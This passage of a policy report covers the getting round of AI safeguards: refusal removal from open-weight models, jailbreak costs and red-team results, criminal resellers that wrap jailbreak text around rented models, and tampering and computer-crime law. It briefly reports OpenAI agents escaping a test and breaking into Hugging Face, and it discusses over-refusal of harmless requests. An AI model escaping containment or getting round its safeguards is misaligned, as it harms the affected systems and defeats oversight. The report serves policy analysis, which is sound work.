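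The liveliest dispute is about hacking. According to Vonk, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known browser flaw in 50 of 410 attempts in Anthropic's tests, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release. One researcher also had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, giving it less than an hour of attention. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

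Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) conclude in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model's lax safeguards significantly increase what malicious actors can do, though they acknowledge that defenders can benefit too. They work for Anthropic, which competes with the model's developer, Z.ai.

Their results also suggest that removing GLM-5.3's safeguards adds fairly little danger. In simulated tests, simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, and an attacker who can do that has little need to edit the weights. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) assessed the previous model, GLM-5.2, in July 2026 and similarly found that its safeguards allowed help with developing attacks even in the unmodified version. For models like these, most of the danger comes from publishing the weights, and a law against tampering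 would barely reduce it.

Removal matters more when the original safeguards work well. The techniques that defeated GLM-5.3 failed against safeguarded Claude models in Anthropic's tests, so someone who obtained an equally well-protected model would gain much more by removing its safeguards. Removing refusals from a weakly protected model may still help an attacker who wants to leave it running for hours, since a single refusal can interrupt the job.

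Sceptics think defenders have the advantage. *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models* (Saxe, 2026) argues that defenders outnumber attackers, have more computing power and can check their software with AI before releasing it. Saxe adds that a skilled and well-funded team could already break into any organisation, and that tools for AI-assisted deception have been available for years without transforming how attackers work. Saxe accepts that attackers can make open-weight models more useful than closed ones by removing the safety training, but still favours wider release because restrictions keep good tools from defenders.

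*When guardrails go wrong*, a letter in the newsletter The Batch, also argues that open models make cyber defence easier. Its example is the summer 2026 attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into the site's systems.

The developer of the removal tool has a political objection to restrictions. He told NPR that if only powerful people can use unrestricted models, the existing power structure will become permanent. His argument is about who should bear the risk, and it could be right even if altered models turn out to be dangerous.

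Test results have not reassured sceptics for long. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts a warning about open-weight models from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, with a joint British and American evaluation in July 2026 of Kimi K3, another open-weight Chinese model. Kimi K3 didn't achieve the most severe kind of attack on any of 41 tasks, while the most capable closed models, with their safeguards off, achieved it on an average of 20. By the end of September, GLM-5.3 was completing attacks on the same benchmark in about 12% of attempts.

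Real attacks are harder to count. According to Blanco's *GLM-5.3* (2026), Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who has defended open models, said on 6 October that nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to GLM-5.3, more than a month after Z.ai published the weights. He thought this weakened the case for banning open models. The lack of known attacks is some evidence for his view, but a month is a short time, and victims often can't tell which model an attacker used.

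Later that month, researchers and companies disclosed so many critical software flaws that people began to speak of "Black October". *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) described this as the moment when the cyber risks of AI started to materialise, though the strain on emergency responders seemed to Lambert to be a sign that the system was working. Defenders disclose flaws as part of fixing them, and they use closed models as well as open ones, so the surge in disclosures can't show how much of the risk came from models without refusals.

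## Getting round safeguards on hosted AI services

Removing the refusals from a downloaded model only has to be done once, but the provider of a hosted model can keep monitoring and changing it. A trick that gets a forbidden answer may stop working within days, or the provider may close the user's account. The user therefore incurs C in the inequality B > C + pL repeatedly. Closing the account is also a small penalty that the provider can impose without going to court.

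Some people get round these safeguards by writing jailbreaks. Others use stolen or fraudulent accounts to get past identity checks and bans. People who don't want to do either themselves can pay a reseller who has already arranged the accounts and sometimes also found a way past the model's refusals.

### How long a jailbreak takes to find

Providers worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work on many different forbidden requests without being redesigned. A narrow jailbreak gets the model to answer only one or a few.

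In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) report one of the best results for defenders. They built a two-stage filter for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A check that takes little compute monitors the model's internal activity during every conversation and sends about 5.5% of traffic to a slower filter, which evaluates the request and the answer together. Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours and 198,000 attempts trying to get answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. No jailbreak produced answers to all eight questions with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give.

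One jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, got more than five answers. It would arguably count as "universal" under a looser definition the paper also mentions, which requires a jailbreak to work consistently on most of the questions.

*Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, contrasts that result with one from April 2026, when AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. OpenAI confirms the six-hour figure. The jailbreak worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including in long exchanges where the model acted as an agent. OpenAI then updated its safeguards several times, but AISI could not check whether the final set worked because the version OpenAI supplied had a configuration problem.

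CNAS credits the change to a stronger attack method that AISI developed in February. That may be part of the explanation, but the two tests involved different companies, dangers and attackers, so they don't measure how far the balance between attackers and defenders shifted. A score of zero depends partly on who is attacking. An earlier version of Anthropic's filter also withstood everyone in the company's bounty programme, but experts outside the programme then broke it with automated tools and a lot of effort.

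Over a longer period, some models' safeguards have become harder to break. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time AISI needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to seven hours in six months, though it eventually broke every system. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives a 40-fold difference in expert effort between two models released six months apart, which is probably the same comparison. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break, so a provider can't count on capability improvements to strengthen its safeguards.

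The cost of jailbreaking a model now varies widely between companies. FAR.AI tested four models against the same automated attacks and estimated what an attacker would spend to find a universal jailbreak for each (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The estimate was $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and under $300 for Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one with these attacks would cost more than $14,000.

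For the two strong models, that figure is weak evidence of what a skilled attacker would need. According to the technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the same method found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 either, and AISI broke that model in six hours, though FAR.AI may have tested it after OpenAI's fixes. A blog post by the security vendor Penligent, *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, is not a strong source, but it says that AISI found universal hacking jailbreaks for GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch, and that OpenAI blocked the ones it learned of.

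The results from September 2026 are better for defenders. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that four outside firms found no jailbreak serious enough to meet the company's criteria. OpenAI found more in its own searches, often with access to the model's private reasoning and the safeguards' internal rules, and added defences against what it found. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports no evidence of a "critical severity jailbreak", which is a weaker claim than finding no universal jailbreak.

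The cost of finding a jailbreak matters because the jailbreak works only until the provider blocks it. Ignoring other costs, a reseller with 100 customers who each pay $12.99 a month would earn about $1,300 a month. At that rate, a $58 jailbreak pays for itself in less than two days, while a $14,000 one takes almost eleven months. If the provider blocks each jailbreak within a month, only the cheap one is worth looking for. This is only a rough guide, as FAR.AI cautions that its estimates assume an attacker using its own toolkit and aren't market prices.

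Jailbreaks can also make a model less useful. Cunningham and colleagues tried two on Claude Opus 4, and its score on a difficult science exam fell from 74% to 49% with one and 32% with the other. Editing out GLM-5.3's refusals caused no such loss. The loss varies a lot between jailbreaks, and Penligent says the ones AISI found for GPT-5.6 seemed to leave its hacking ability intact.

### Telling a minor jailbreak from a serious one

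A jailbreak can be anything from a prank to an emergency. CNAS proposes judging each case on four axes, which the table applies to two invented examples. In the first, a student finds a prompt that gets a homework assistant to explain how a famous, long-fixed browser flaw worked, and posts the prompt on a forum. In the second, a small criminal group finds a jailbreak that gets a leading model to help with almost any hacking task, and keeps it secret.

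| Axis | What it measures | The student's jailbreak | The group's jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Universality | How many requests it works on, in one field or several | One request | Most requests in one field |
| Depth | Whether it lasts for one reply, a conversation or long work as an agent | One reply | Hours of work as an agent |
| Unlocks | How dangerous the material is, and whether people could get it anyway | Textbook material | Working attacks on unknown flaws in hospital software |
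| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce it | Anyone who reads the forum | One skilled team |

The student's jailbreak is far more widely available but hardly matters, because it unlocks nothing dangerous, and the provider can patch it whenever convenient. The provider needs to patch the group's jailbreak immediately and search for the accounts involved. Under CNAS's proposal, the government would also help likely targets strengthen their defences. If the group published its method, even a fast patch might come too late for some hospitals.

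CNAS doesn't give a formula for combining the axes, but a draft scale from Anthropic adds up scores on four similar axes to give a level from 0 to 4. It distinguishes between how hard a jailbreak is to obtain and how much work it takes to turn into an attack, but has no separate axis for depth. Adding up scores could underrate a devastating jailbreak that only one team knows about. Perhaps for this reason, assessors may raise the calculated level but never lower it.

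A jailbreak gets level 0 on this scale if it gives attackers nothing beyond their existing tools, no matter how many people have the jailbreak. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw before then would have been severe, but the same jailbreak would get level 0 today because every scanner detects the flaw.

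This comparison with existing tools is sensible, but it also favoured Anthropic in a dispute over its own product. In June 2026 Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, which led the US government to restrict the model. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the jailbreak produced code for exploiting one software flaw, and that every other model the company tested, including much weaker ones, could produce the same demonstration. If so, the jailbreak belongs near the student's end of the table. But providers have an interest in giving jailbreaks of their own models low scores. CNAS proposes that CAISI and the National Security Agency set up a process to reproduce and assess each reported jailbreak.

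### Stolen accounts and resold access

Closing an account deters people only if a new one is hard to get. Okta's *Inside the underground market for AI access* analyzes data stolen from 5,871 infected machines in 162 countries, which appeared on the messaging service Telegram on 2 August 2026. Okta, which sells login security, found thousands of valid session tokens (data that keeps a user logged in) for major technology and AI companies. It also found dozens of working API keys, which let a program use a service and bill the owner's account. Many of the tokens were for general Google, Microsoft or Amazon logins, so the data doesn't show how many people wanted AI access in particular.

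Criminals do sell such access, though. Sophos, another security company, has seen sellers on criminal forums offer shared accounts and brokered API keys for ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The Hacker News' *Poison Claude Sells Discounted Claude Access* (2026) reports that Okta found more than half a dozen services advertising illegal access to AI models. One of them, Poison Claude, sells cheap access to Claude by exploiting free promotional credits, and its operator can see everything customers type. A later section covers Microsoft's lawsuit over the same kind of trade, against a group it calls Storm-2139.

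Discounted access doesn't by itself remove the model's refusals. Kriminal, a subscription service that advertises "no filters, no guardrails", also claims to sell answers the model would normally refuse to give. Security researchers at ThreatDown, the business arm of Malwarebytes, published an investigation of the service on 19 August 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Criminal AI tool Kriminal is mostly just Grok with a jailbreak* (2026).

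Kriminal is an AI chat website on the open web, indexed by Google, that charges from $12.99 to $99 a month in cryptocurrency. It offers help with writing exploits, compiling files on people and creating false identities. It told potential customers on a cybercrime network that it wasn't a jailbreak around someone else's model. But ThreatDown's *How Grok unknowingly powers cybercrime* reports that the website's code lists Grok as the main engine for all chats, with models from Mistral and Meta for specialist tasks. Kriminal also offers Claude for long documents, though the code doesn't show how it gets access. It adds a block of text to every request to try to make these models ignore their safeguards.

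Kriminal's code contains strong evidence that the service rents its models, including links to the pages where its operators top up their credit. The service identified itself as Grok 4 when the researchers asked, but the code lists versions of Grok 3. ThreatDown treats such answers as only suggestive, since operators can make a service say whatever they like.

It is less clear how well Kriminal works, because ThreatDown doesn't say how often the jailbreak succeeds. Kriminal claims more than 2,300 active users and 18,400 messages, or about eight messages per user, so it may be a small business despite its menacing website. Rapid7, also a security company, describes many criminal AI services as short-lived or deceptive, and some as little more than public models sold at inflated prices.

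ThreatDown argues that resellers like this are resilient because each supplier sees only its own part. The payment company doesn't know what a payment bought, and the network company doesn't know what the traffic is for. The argument is weaker for xAI, which receives the requests themselves. If xAI closed the account, Kriminal would lose its main model until its operators opened another account or switched to a different model.

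### Patches, bans and identity checks

Developers can quickly patch a known jailbreak. After the Amazon report, Anthropic trained a new filter that blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases, and it returned the model to service within three weeks of suspending it. Finding jailbreaks before attackers do takes more work. OpenAI used over 700,000 hours of computing time on high-end chips, an amount few attackers could match, to search for universal jailbreaks of GPT-5.6.

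Providers can also respond to suspicious customers without banning them. OpenAI may watch an account more closely, switch it to a version of the model that refuses more, or suspend it. An app maker can tag each request with an identifier for the user who sent it, so OpenAI can act against one person instead of cutting off the whole app. Bans based on patterns of use will still catch some honest people, and OpenAI calls account enforcement "a coarse tool" in fields where attackers and defenders ask similar questions.

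Identity checks ease that problem by letting the provider give more help to people it has vetted. Security testers often write a small demonstration attack to check whether a flaw is real. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with ordinary access and 92% with vetted access. To keep thieves out of vetted accounts, OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger login protection.

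The 2.4% figure also shows how much honest users lose if they haven't been vetted. Providers block some requests they believe are harmless, because a filter that allows every borderline request will also allow some attacks. Anthropic calls this a "safety margin" and made it much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. The patch for the Amazon jailbreak then blocked more harmless requests during routine programming.

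The same OpenAI system card reports a test of biology safeguards by SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group. GPT-6 Astra refused 82.9% of the requests it should have refused, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The trade-off was that it also blocked 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%.

The effect looks much milder when averaged across all users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes Anthropic's early figure that more than 95% of Fable 5 sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model. Most people don't ask about viruses or software flaws, so biologists and security workers probably account for a disproportionate share of the remaining sessions. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) warns that the company's checks may also interrupt work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity.

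Better engineering can reduce the number of harmless requests that safeguards block. During a month of real traffic, a filter built by Cunningham and colleagues flagged 0.05% of requests, compared with 0.38% for an earlier system. It covered only weapons of mass destruction, not hacking, which is a harder case. Anthropic says that Fable 5.1's safeguards block fewer harmless requests than Fable 5's did at launch, and that they let every user look for flaws in source code.

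All of these measures depend on the provider wanting to use them. FAR.AI says other companies already run defences that would fix the weaknesses it found in Grok and Gemini. An attacker whom Claude refuses can try another model, so a strict provider may mostly be sending attackers to less strict ones. Gleave reports in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that only OpenAI and Anthropic give outside researchers a concrete way to report a jailbreak. Even when a company accepts a report, it decides for itself how serious the problem is and when to fix it.

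## Bans on tampering with AI content labels and self-driving vehicles

Patches and closed accounts work only on a service that the provider still runs. A car on the road or an image on social media is beyond the provider's control, so some lawmakers have banned the tampering itself. Under such a ban, a prosecutor doesn't have to show that the tampering hurt anyone. How much the ban deters depends on which acts it covers, what intent it requires, whether it covers people who supply the tools, how heavy the penalty is and whether anyone enforces it.

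### Britain's vehicle-tampering offence

Section 25 of Britain's Road Traffic Act 1988 makes it an offence to tamper with a vehicle's brake "or other part of its mechanism" without lawful authority or reasonable cause. The offence applies only when the vehicle is on a road or in a council car park. The Act does not define "mechanism", which mattered little when cars were mostly mechanical.

The word "mechanism" is harder to apply to a self-driving car. The Law Commission and Scottish Law Commission, which advise on law reform in Britain, spent four years reviewing the law on such vehicles. In *Automated Vehicles* (2022), they concluded that it was not completely clear whether "mechanism" included sensors and software. They recommended extending the offence to anything that is physically part of an automated vehicle, including its sensors and any software installed in it.

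They considered this a small gap. People might hack a self-driving vehicle, stand in front of it or spray paint its sensors, but existing offences, such as damaging a vehicle or obstructing the highway, already covered most conceivable interference.

Parliament adopted the recommendation, in different words, through section 55 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. There, "mechanism" includes equipment designed to let the vehicle's motion "be controlled other than by an individual in the vehicle", or to facilitate such control. It also includes any software or other electronic information stored in that equipment. Rewriting the control software would therefore count as tampering with the mechanism, and presumably altering a stored map that the system steers by would too.

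Because this definition depends on what the equipment is for, it is unclear whether it covers driver monitors. The camera in a partially automated car watches the driver and doesn't control the car's motion. A prosecutor could argue that the camera facilitates automated control, or that it is part of the "mechanism" in the ordinary sense, since section 55 adds to the word's meaning without replacing it. A gadget that fools the monitor without altering anything is a harder case, because a court might not call that tampering.

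A bigger limitation is that the offence mainly covers people who tamper with someone else's car. Owners presumably have lawful authority to alter their own cars, at least for the purposes of section 25, and they have the most to gain from disabling a monitor that annoys them.

The law may do more about suppliers. According to the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 Explanatory Notes* (2024), the Act also extends the existing offences of fitting and supplying defective or unsuitable parts to cover software. A garage that sold an update to switch off a safety check might commit an offence, even if the customer had asked for it.

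The penalty for tampering under section 25 is a fine of at most £1,000, and section 55 doesn't change it. With a hypothetical 2% chance of conviction, the expected fine would be at most £20.

Dangerous interference is a much more serious crime, with a maximum sentence of seven years in prison. In England and Wales, section 22A of the 1988 Act applies to anyone who "intentionally and without lawful authority or reasonable cause" interferes with a vehicle, a road or traffic equipment in a way that a reasonable person would find obviously dangerous. Nobody has to be injured, and defendants can be convicted even if they saw no danger themselves. Someone who makes a car ignore red lights could face up to seven years, while someone who deletes a map so that a parked car won't set off has probably committed only the tampering offence.

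The commissions also recommended an aggravated version of the section 22A offence, for cases where the interference leads an automated vehicle to kill or seriously injure someone. Prosecutors could already charge manslaughter after a death, but critics had objected to using one form of it in such cases, and the limits of the other are unclear. The commissions did not recommend the aggravated offence for Scotland, because the Scottish common-law offence of culpable and reckless conduct already covers this behaviour.

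Section 55 was not in force on 1 August 2025. Wright, Argo and Machin (2025) reported in *Implementing the umbrella scheme for AVs on public roads* that only the Act's general provisions had taken effect by then and that the government planned to implement the rest in 2027. Until section 55 takes effect, a prosecutor in a software case must argue that the undefined word already covers software, or rely on section 22A or computer-crime law.

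### A device that silenced Tesla's warnings

American regulators have stopped the sale of a tampering device without needing a specific offence of tampering. Tesla's driver-assistance system, Autopilot, warns drivers when it doesn't detect their hands on the steering wheel. In 2018 a company was selling a "nag reduction device" called Autopilot Buddy, whose main function was to disable this feature. NHTSA's *Consumer Advisory* (2018) announced on 19 June that the agency had sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. The company had until 29 June to certify that it had ended all marketing, sales and distribution of the device in the United States.

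NHTSA could act against the Autopilot Buddy because it regulates motor vehicle equipment, including devices that people add to a car after buying it. The agency did not have to find a car with the device fitted or prove what any driver intended. *Autopilot Buddy Reviewed By NHTSA, Gets Banned in U.S*, an article on the consumer site CarComplaints, reports that the agency considered the device illegal because it disabled safety warnings.

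The seller replied that the device was "designed for closed track use only". Car Throttle's *'Autopilot Cheat' Device Under Fire From NHTSA* (2018) questioned why anyone would want it on a track. The company first said on its website that it was not taking US orders, and later listed the product as discontinued.

One letter thus seems to have been enough, and the agency announced no fine or criminal charge. A business with a name, a website and stock to sell is easy for a regulator to act against. It is much less clear whether the letter made drivers more attentive, since people who already owned the device could keep using it. Another seller could also offer a similar device under a more innocent description, and the agency would then have to start again.

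The regulator put pressure on businesses and left owners alone, as with the seat-belt interlocks of 1974. That may be sensible when a few companies supply everyone, but it does nothing about owners who can defeat the safeguard without buying anything.

### Why labels disappear

People can remove a label from AI-generated content without meaning to. The Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), in *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China*, describes label data stored in a file as fragile. Taking a screenshot, converting the file to another format or uploading it to a second platform can remove the data. Watermarks in the image itself are harder to lose, but strong compression or software that reconstructs the picture can damage them.

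Other people remove labels deliberately. They may want a fabricated news photograph to look real, or worry that buyers will dismiss their artwork as mechanical. Free software and paid services can remove visible marks. OCPL reports that some AI companies' own editing services can remove the marks those companies add, whether by design or oversight.

A file whose label was deliberately removed looks much like one that lost its label by accident or never had one, so a ban on removal is hard to enforce from the file alone. An investigator also needs the original file, a confession, or evidence that a suspect bought a removal service.

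Good figures on how many labels survive are hard to find. The closest is a test by Indicator, a publication about online deception. Its journalists uploaded several hundred synthetic images and videos to five large platforms, including TikTok and YouTube, and the platforms failed to label most of them, according to Indicator's *Fake images of an X feature that hasn't launched, LLM brain rot*. The test doesn't show how often the hidden data survived, because a missing label could mean either that the data was lost during the upload or that the platform had it and ignored it.

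When the hidden data is gone, platforms can try to recognise AI content by its appearance. OCPL cites commercial detectors that scored 91% on images made entirely by AI but 55% when AI had edited only part of a real image. Detectors can also lose up to 40 percentage points of accuracy on images from a newer model that wasn't in their training data. These figures don't measure how often labels survive, but they suggest that AI content often avoids detection once its label is stripped.

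### China's ban on malicious removal

China bans removing labels from AI-generated content and supplying tools to remove them. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025) is an unofficial English translation of the rules, which took effect on 1 September 2025. The rules require both explicit and implicit labels. An explicit label is something people can see or hear, such as a caption on an image. An implicit label is data in the file that identifies the company whose service made the content and gives the content a reference number.

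Article 10 of the measures bars any organisation or individual from "maliciously" deleting, altering, fabricating or concealing a label, or providing tools or services for others to do so. Fabrication matters because a false label could discredit a genuine photograph.

The measures don't define "maliciously". The word presumably protects someone who loses the data by taking a screenshot. It is less clear whether it protects an illustrator who crops out an ugly mark but tells everyone that AI made the picture. The ban on tools depends on the same word, so a seller could argue that customers had innocent reasons. That would be a good argument for a company that sells general photo-editing software, but a weaker one for a shop that advertises the removal of AI labels.

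Article 10 sets no penalty. Under Article 13, regulators deal with violations under other laws and regulations, so the penalty depends on which of those they apply.

The measures also let a user ask the provider for a copy without a visible label. The provider may agree after making clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content, and must keep records for at least six months. The implicit label must stay in the file. This option should reduce demand for removal tools among artists and advertisers, who may object to a caption across their work but not to hidden data.

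Commercial practice has weakened this effect. OCPL found that Dreamina, an image and video service owned by ByteDance, watermarks content made by free users but not by paying subscribers. Free users can therefore remove the watermark with a free tool instead of paying for a subscription. ByteDance's overseas video service, Seedance 2.0, adds no watermark by default, and people in China can reach it by disguising their location.

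Content may still be labeled after someone removes its original label, because platforms have to run their own checks. If a platform finds an implicit label, it must add a visible notice that the content is AI-generated. If it finds none but the uploader declares that AI made the content, the notice says the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration but the platform detects signs of AI, it must mark the content as suspected of being AI-generated.

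Detectors also mistake some human work for AI output. OCPL reports that digital artists in China have livestreamed themselves drawing to prove they don't use AI, and argues that wrongful flags push people towards evasion. If so, mistaken labels increase demand for removal tools, just as needless refusals increase demand for altered models.

### Takedowns and campaigns in China

In February 2026 China's internet regulator announced penalties against 13,421 accounts and the removal of more than 543,000 items, according to TechNode's *China cyberspace regulators crack down on unlabeled AI-generated content* (2026). *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin* (Li, 2026) calls this the first major enforcement action disclosed since labels became mandatory.

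Merits & Tree's *人工智能月刊* (2026), a Chinese law firm's monthly bulletin on AI, summarises five groups of cases that the regulator chose as examples, most of which had little to do with tampering. Four concerned people who had published unlabelled content, including fake fires and cloned celebrities. In the fifth, social media accounts had shared tutorials and software for removing labels, and online shops had sold them. The regulator reported action against the accounts and said the products were no longer on sale. The bulletin mentions no fines or criminal charges in these cases.

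Platforms have also added their own penalties. TMTPost (2026) reports that the social media platform RedNote promised severe penalties for tutorials on removing AI labels. RedNote can impose these penalties without proving malice in court, though losing an account is a weak deterrent for anyone who can open another.

Companies that fail to add labels face more direct pressure. In April 2026 regulators took action against the video editor CapCut, the character app Catbox and Dreamina. China Daily reports that local authorities summoned the operators, ordered them to correct the problem and imposed "strict penalties on responsible personnel". A large company can't shut down and reopen under a new name the next day, as a small online shop might.

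The tools remain on the market despite the campaigns. Nearly ten months after the measures took effect, OCPL described a "thriving ecosystem" of removal tools and techniques, including paid services on Taobao, one of the shopping sites named in the February cases. In early June, its researcher found many clearly AI-generated videos without labels on RedNote and WeChat.

Scale is part of the problem. OCPL cites a campaign that cleared 960,000 items of various kinds in two months, or about 16,000 a day, while people in China upload more than 130 million videos a day. Most of those videos presumably break no rule, but regulators have to rely on the platforms to find the ones that do.

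OCPL argues that regulators tolerate some evasion and use repeated campaigns to keep it within limits, rather than aiming for perfect compliance. This is plausible. A takedown may discourage a casual user who would have bought the first tool that came up in a search, but it probably does little to deter a seller who loses one listing and no money.

### The proposed COPIED Act

In the United States, senators from both parties introduced the COPIED Act in July 2024 and again in April 2025. The bill would make it illegal to further an unfair or deceptive commercial practice by knowingly removing, altering or disabling information about where content came from. It would also bar large platforms from removing the information, except for security research. The Federal Trade Commission, state attorneys general and the owners of affected content could bring cases. The bill will lapse if Congress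 doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

The bill's mental requirement limits its reach. It would cover someone who strips the label from a synthetic product photograph to deceive customers, but it might not cover someone with nothing to sell who strips the label from a fake picture of a politician to deceive people. The prosecutor or claimant would also have to show that the person knew about the label, which is difficult when a file can lose its label during an ordinary upload.

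Other laws deal with label removal less directly. California requires providers to revoke the licences of people who disable a model's labelling, and copyright law restricts some tools for defeating technical protections.

### Whether a ban could cover model refusals

A legislature could similarly ban people from removing an open-weight model's refusals. But enforcement against vehicle tampering and label removal relies on records and inspections that mostly don't exist for a downloaded model.

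| What an investigator needs | Self-driving vehicle | Content on a platform | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| A link to a person | Registration and insurance | A user account | Sometimes an anonymous upload, often nothing |
| A chance to inspect | Roadside checks and vehicle tests | Scans when someone uploads a file | Tests of published copies only |
| A description of the intact safeguard | The design that regulators approved | In China, a national standard for labels | None that the law recognises |
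| A record of use | Driving data, which the Law Commissions want kept for 39 months | Some provider and platform records | Whatever the user chooses to keep |

Copying section 25 would achieve little because it exempts people with lawful authority, and anyone who downloads a model under a permissive licence has the developer's permission to change it. A useful ban would have to apply even when the provider doesn't object. That would restrict what people may do with their own copy much more, and the legislature would have to justify it by the danger to others.

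Section 22A is aimed at that danger, but its test would be hard to apply to models. Cutting a car's brakes is obviously dangerous, but whether it is dangerous to remove a model's refusals depends on what the model can do and how well the refusals worked. A jury would need to hear from experts, who would disagree with each other.

China's requirement of malice would protect researchers and firms that weaken a model's refusals by accident. It would probably also protect hobbyists who publish altered models on principle, since they can say they mean no harm. Many of the altered models that other people use come from these hobbyists, so a ban limited to malicious removal would miss an important source of them.

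Lawmakers would also have to define removal. China's labelling standard specifies details such as the size of a visible mark, which an inspector can measure. No comparable standard exists for refusals. The copy of GLM-5.3 that Anthropic altered lost nearly all its refusals, which is removal by any reasonable definition. But if a law firm trained a model on its contracts and the refusal rate fell from 90% to 75%, a ban with no threshold might cover the firm. If the ban set a threshold, people would be tempted to stop just short of it.

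Tampering with a published model's refusals may be easier to prove than stripping the label from a photograph. An investigator who finds an altered model on a public site can compare its weights with the original and run both through the same tests. The person who uploaded it has often advertised the change as well. But these checks won't identify the uploader or show what people do with private copies.

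Banning supply looks more practical than banning alteration. NHTSA sent its letter to a seller, and China's cases against label removal involved people who advertised tools and tutorials. A regulator could similarly order a company to stop selling access to an altered model, or order a hosting site to remove copies of it.

However, such an order would do less than the 2018 letter did. Every driver who wanted to silence the warnings that way needed their own device, so ending production stopped the supply. But anyone who saves a copy of an altered model can share it with any number of people after the original seller has gone. A supply ban would work best against models too large for people to run themselves, because their users depend on a company with the necessary hardware.

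A supply ban would also do more harm to legitimate users. A device that hides a driver's inattention has no obvious honest use, but security testers and researchers have good reasons to want a model without refusals. The law would need to exempt them, and someone other than the model's provider would have to decide who qualifies.

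## Computer-crime and anti-circumvention law

The United States has no general ban on removing an AI model's safeguards, so prosecutors and providers rely on older laws, mainly the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act and section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which protects digital locks. Both laws are strong against people who steal access to a hosted service, but they fit poorly when a customer uses prompts to get around a model's refusals or when someone edits the refusals out of a downloaded copy.

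### What counts as hacking

Congress passed the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act in 1986, when the internet linked only about 2,000 computers, according to *Rebooting the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2025) by the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that has campaigned for years to narrow the Act. Lawmakers were thinking of a "technologically sophisticated criminal who breaks into computerized data files", a phrase quoted in the law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026).

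The main offence is intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or in a way that "exceeds authorized access", and obtaining information from a "protected computer". *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?* (Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar, 2024) explains that courts treat any computer linked to the internet as protected, and that merely looking at data is probably enough to obtain it. A case about a hosted AI model easily meets both requirements, so it depends mostly on authorization. A first offence normally carries up to a year in prison, or up to five years if the person did it for profit.

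The Act also punishes damaging a computer, and it defines damage as impairing the "integrity or availability" of data or a system. One court found damage when a union's campaign of calls and emails clogged a company's systems. An ordinary jailbreak gets one person a forbidden answer and leaves the service working for everyone else, so it's unlikely to count as damage. An attack that took the service down, or changed what other customers saw, probably would.

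Victims can also sue, generally after losing at least $5,000, so a provider can bring its own case without waiting for a prosecutor.

In *Van Buren* (2021), the Supreme Court considered what "exceeds authorized access" means. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, used his valid login to a police database to look up information for money, in what turned out to be an FBI sting. A jury convicted him, but the Supreme Court sided with him 6–3, as *The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act After Van Buren* recounts.

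The Court described its test as a gate that is either up or down. Someone with lawful access to a system only has to stay out of areas that are off limits, such as particular files, folders or databases. For someone with no right to use the system, the gate is down and any access is unauthorized.

The ruling removed a serious risk for people who study AI. A year earlier, *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (2020) had warned that testing a system in ways its terms of service forbade could violate the Act in some parts of the country.

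Federal prosecutors have since adopted a similar position. According to the law firm Proskauer, Justice Department policy rules out charging someone with exceeding authorized access solely for breaching the terms of a public web service. Prosecutors can still charge a user who accesses someone else's account.

### A paying customer who jailbreaks a model

Suppose a customer with a paid account finds a jailbreak that gets a model to explain how to make a weapon. The customer is authorized to use the service. The legal question is whether the material behind the model's safeguards is a separate area that the customer is not authorized to access.

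Albert and colleagues find support for two answers in *Van Buren*. Some passages suggest that a person has to enter another part of the computer to exceed authorized access, and a jailbreaker only types into the chat box. Albert and colleagues compare the jailbreaker to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret, which may be wrong but isn't breaking in.

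Other passages suggest that obtaining information from an off-limits area by any route is enough. On that reading, a successful jailbreak might be a crime if a content filter can mark an area as off limits. Albert and colleagues conclude that prosecutors could make a reasonable but not definitive case against jailbreakers.

The second reading works best when the jailbreak extracts something that already exists, such as private training data or the hidden instructions an app maker gives its model. It works less well for most forbidden answers, such as weapon instructions, because the model composes them in response to the request rather than retrieving them from a restricted file.

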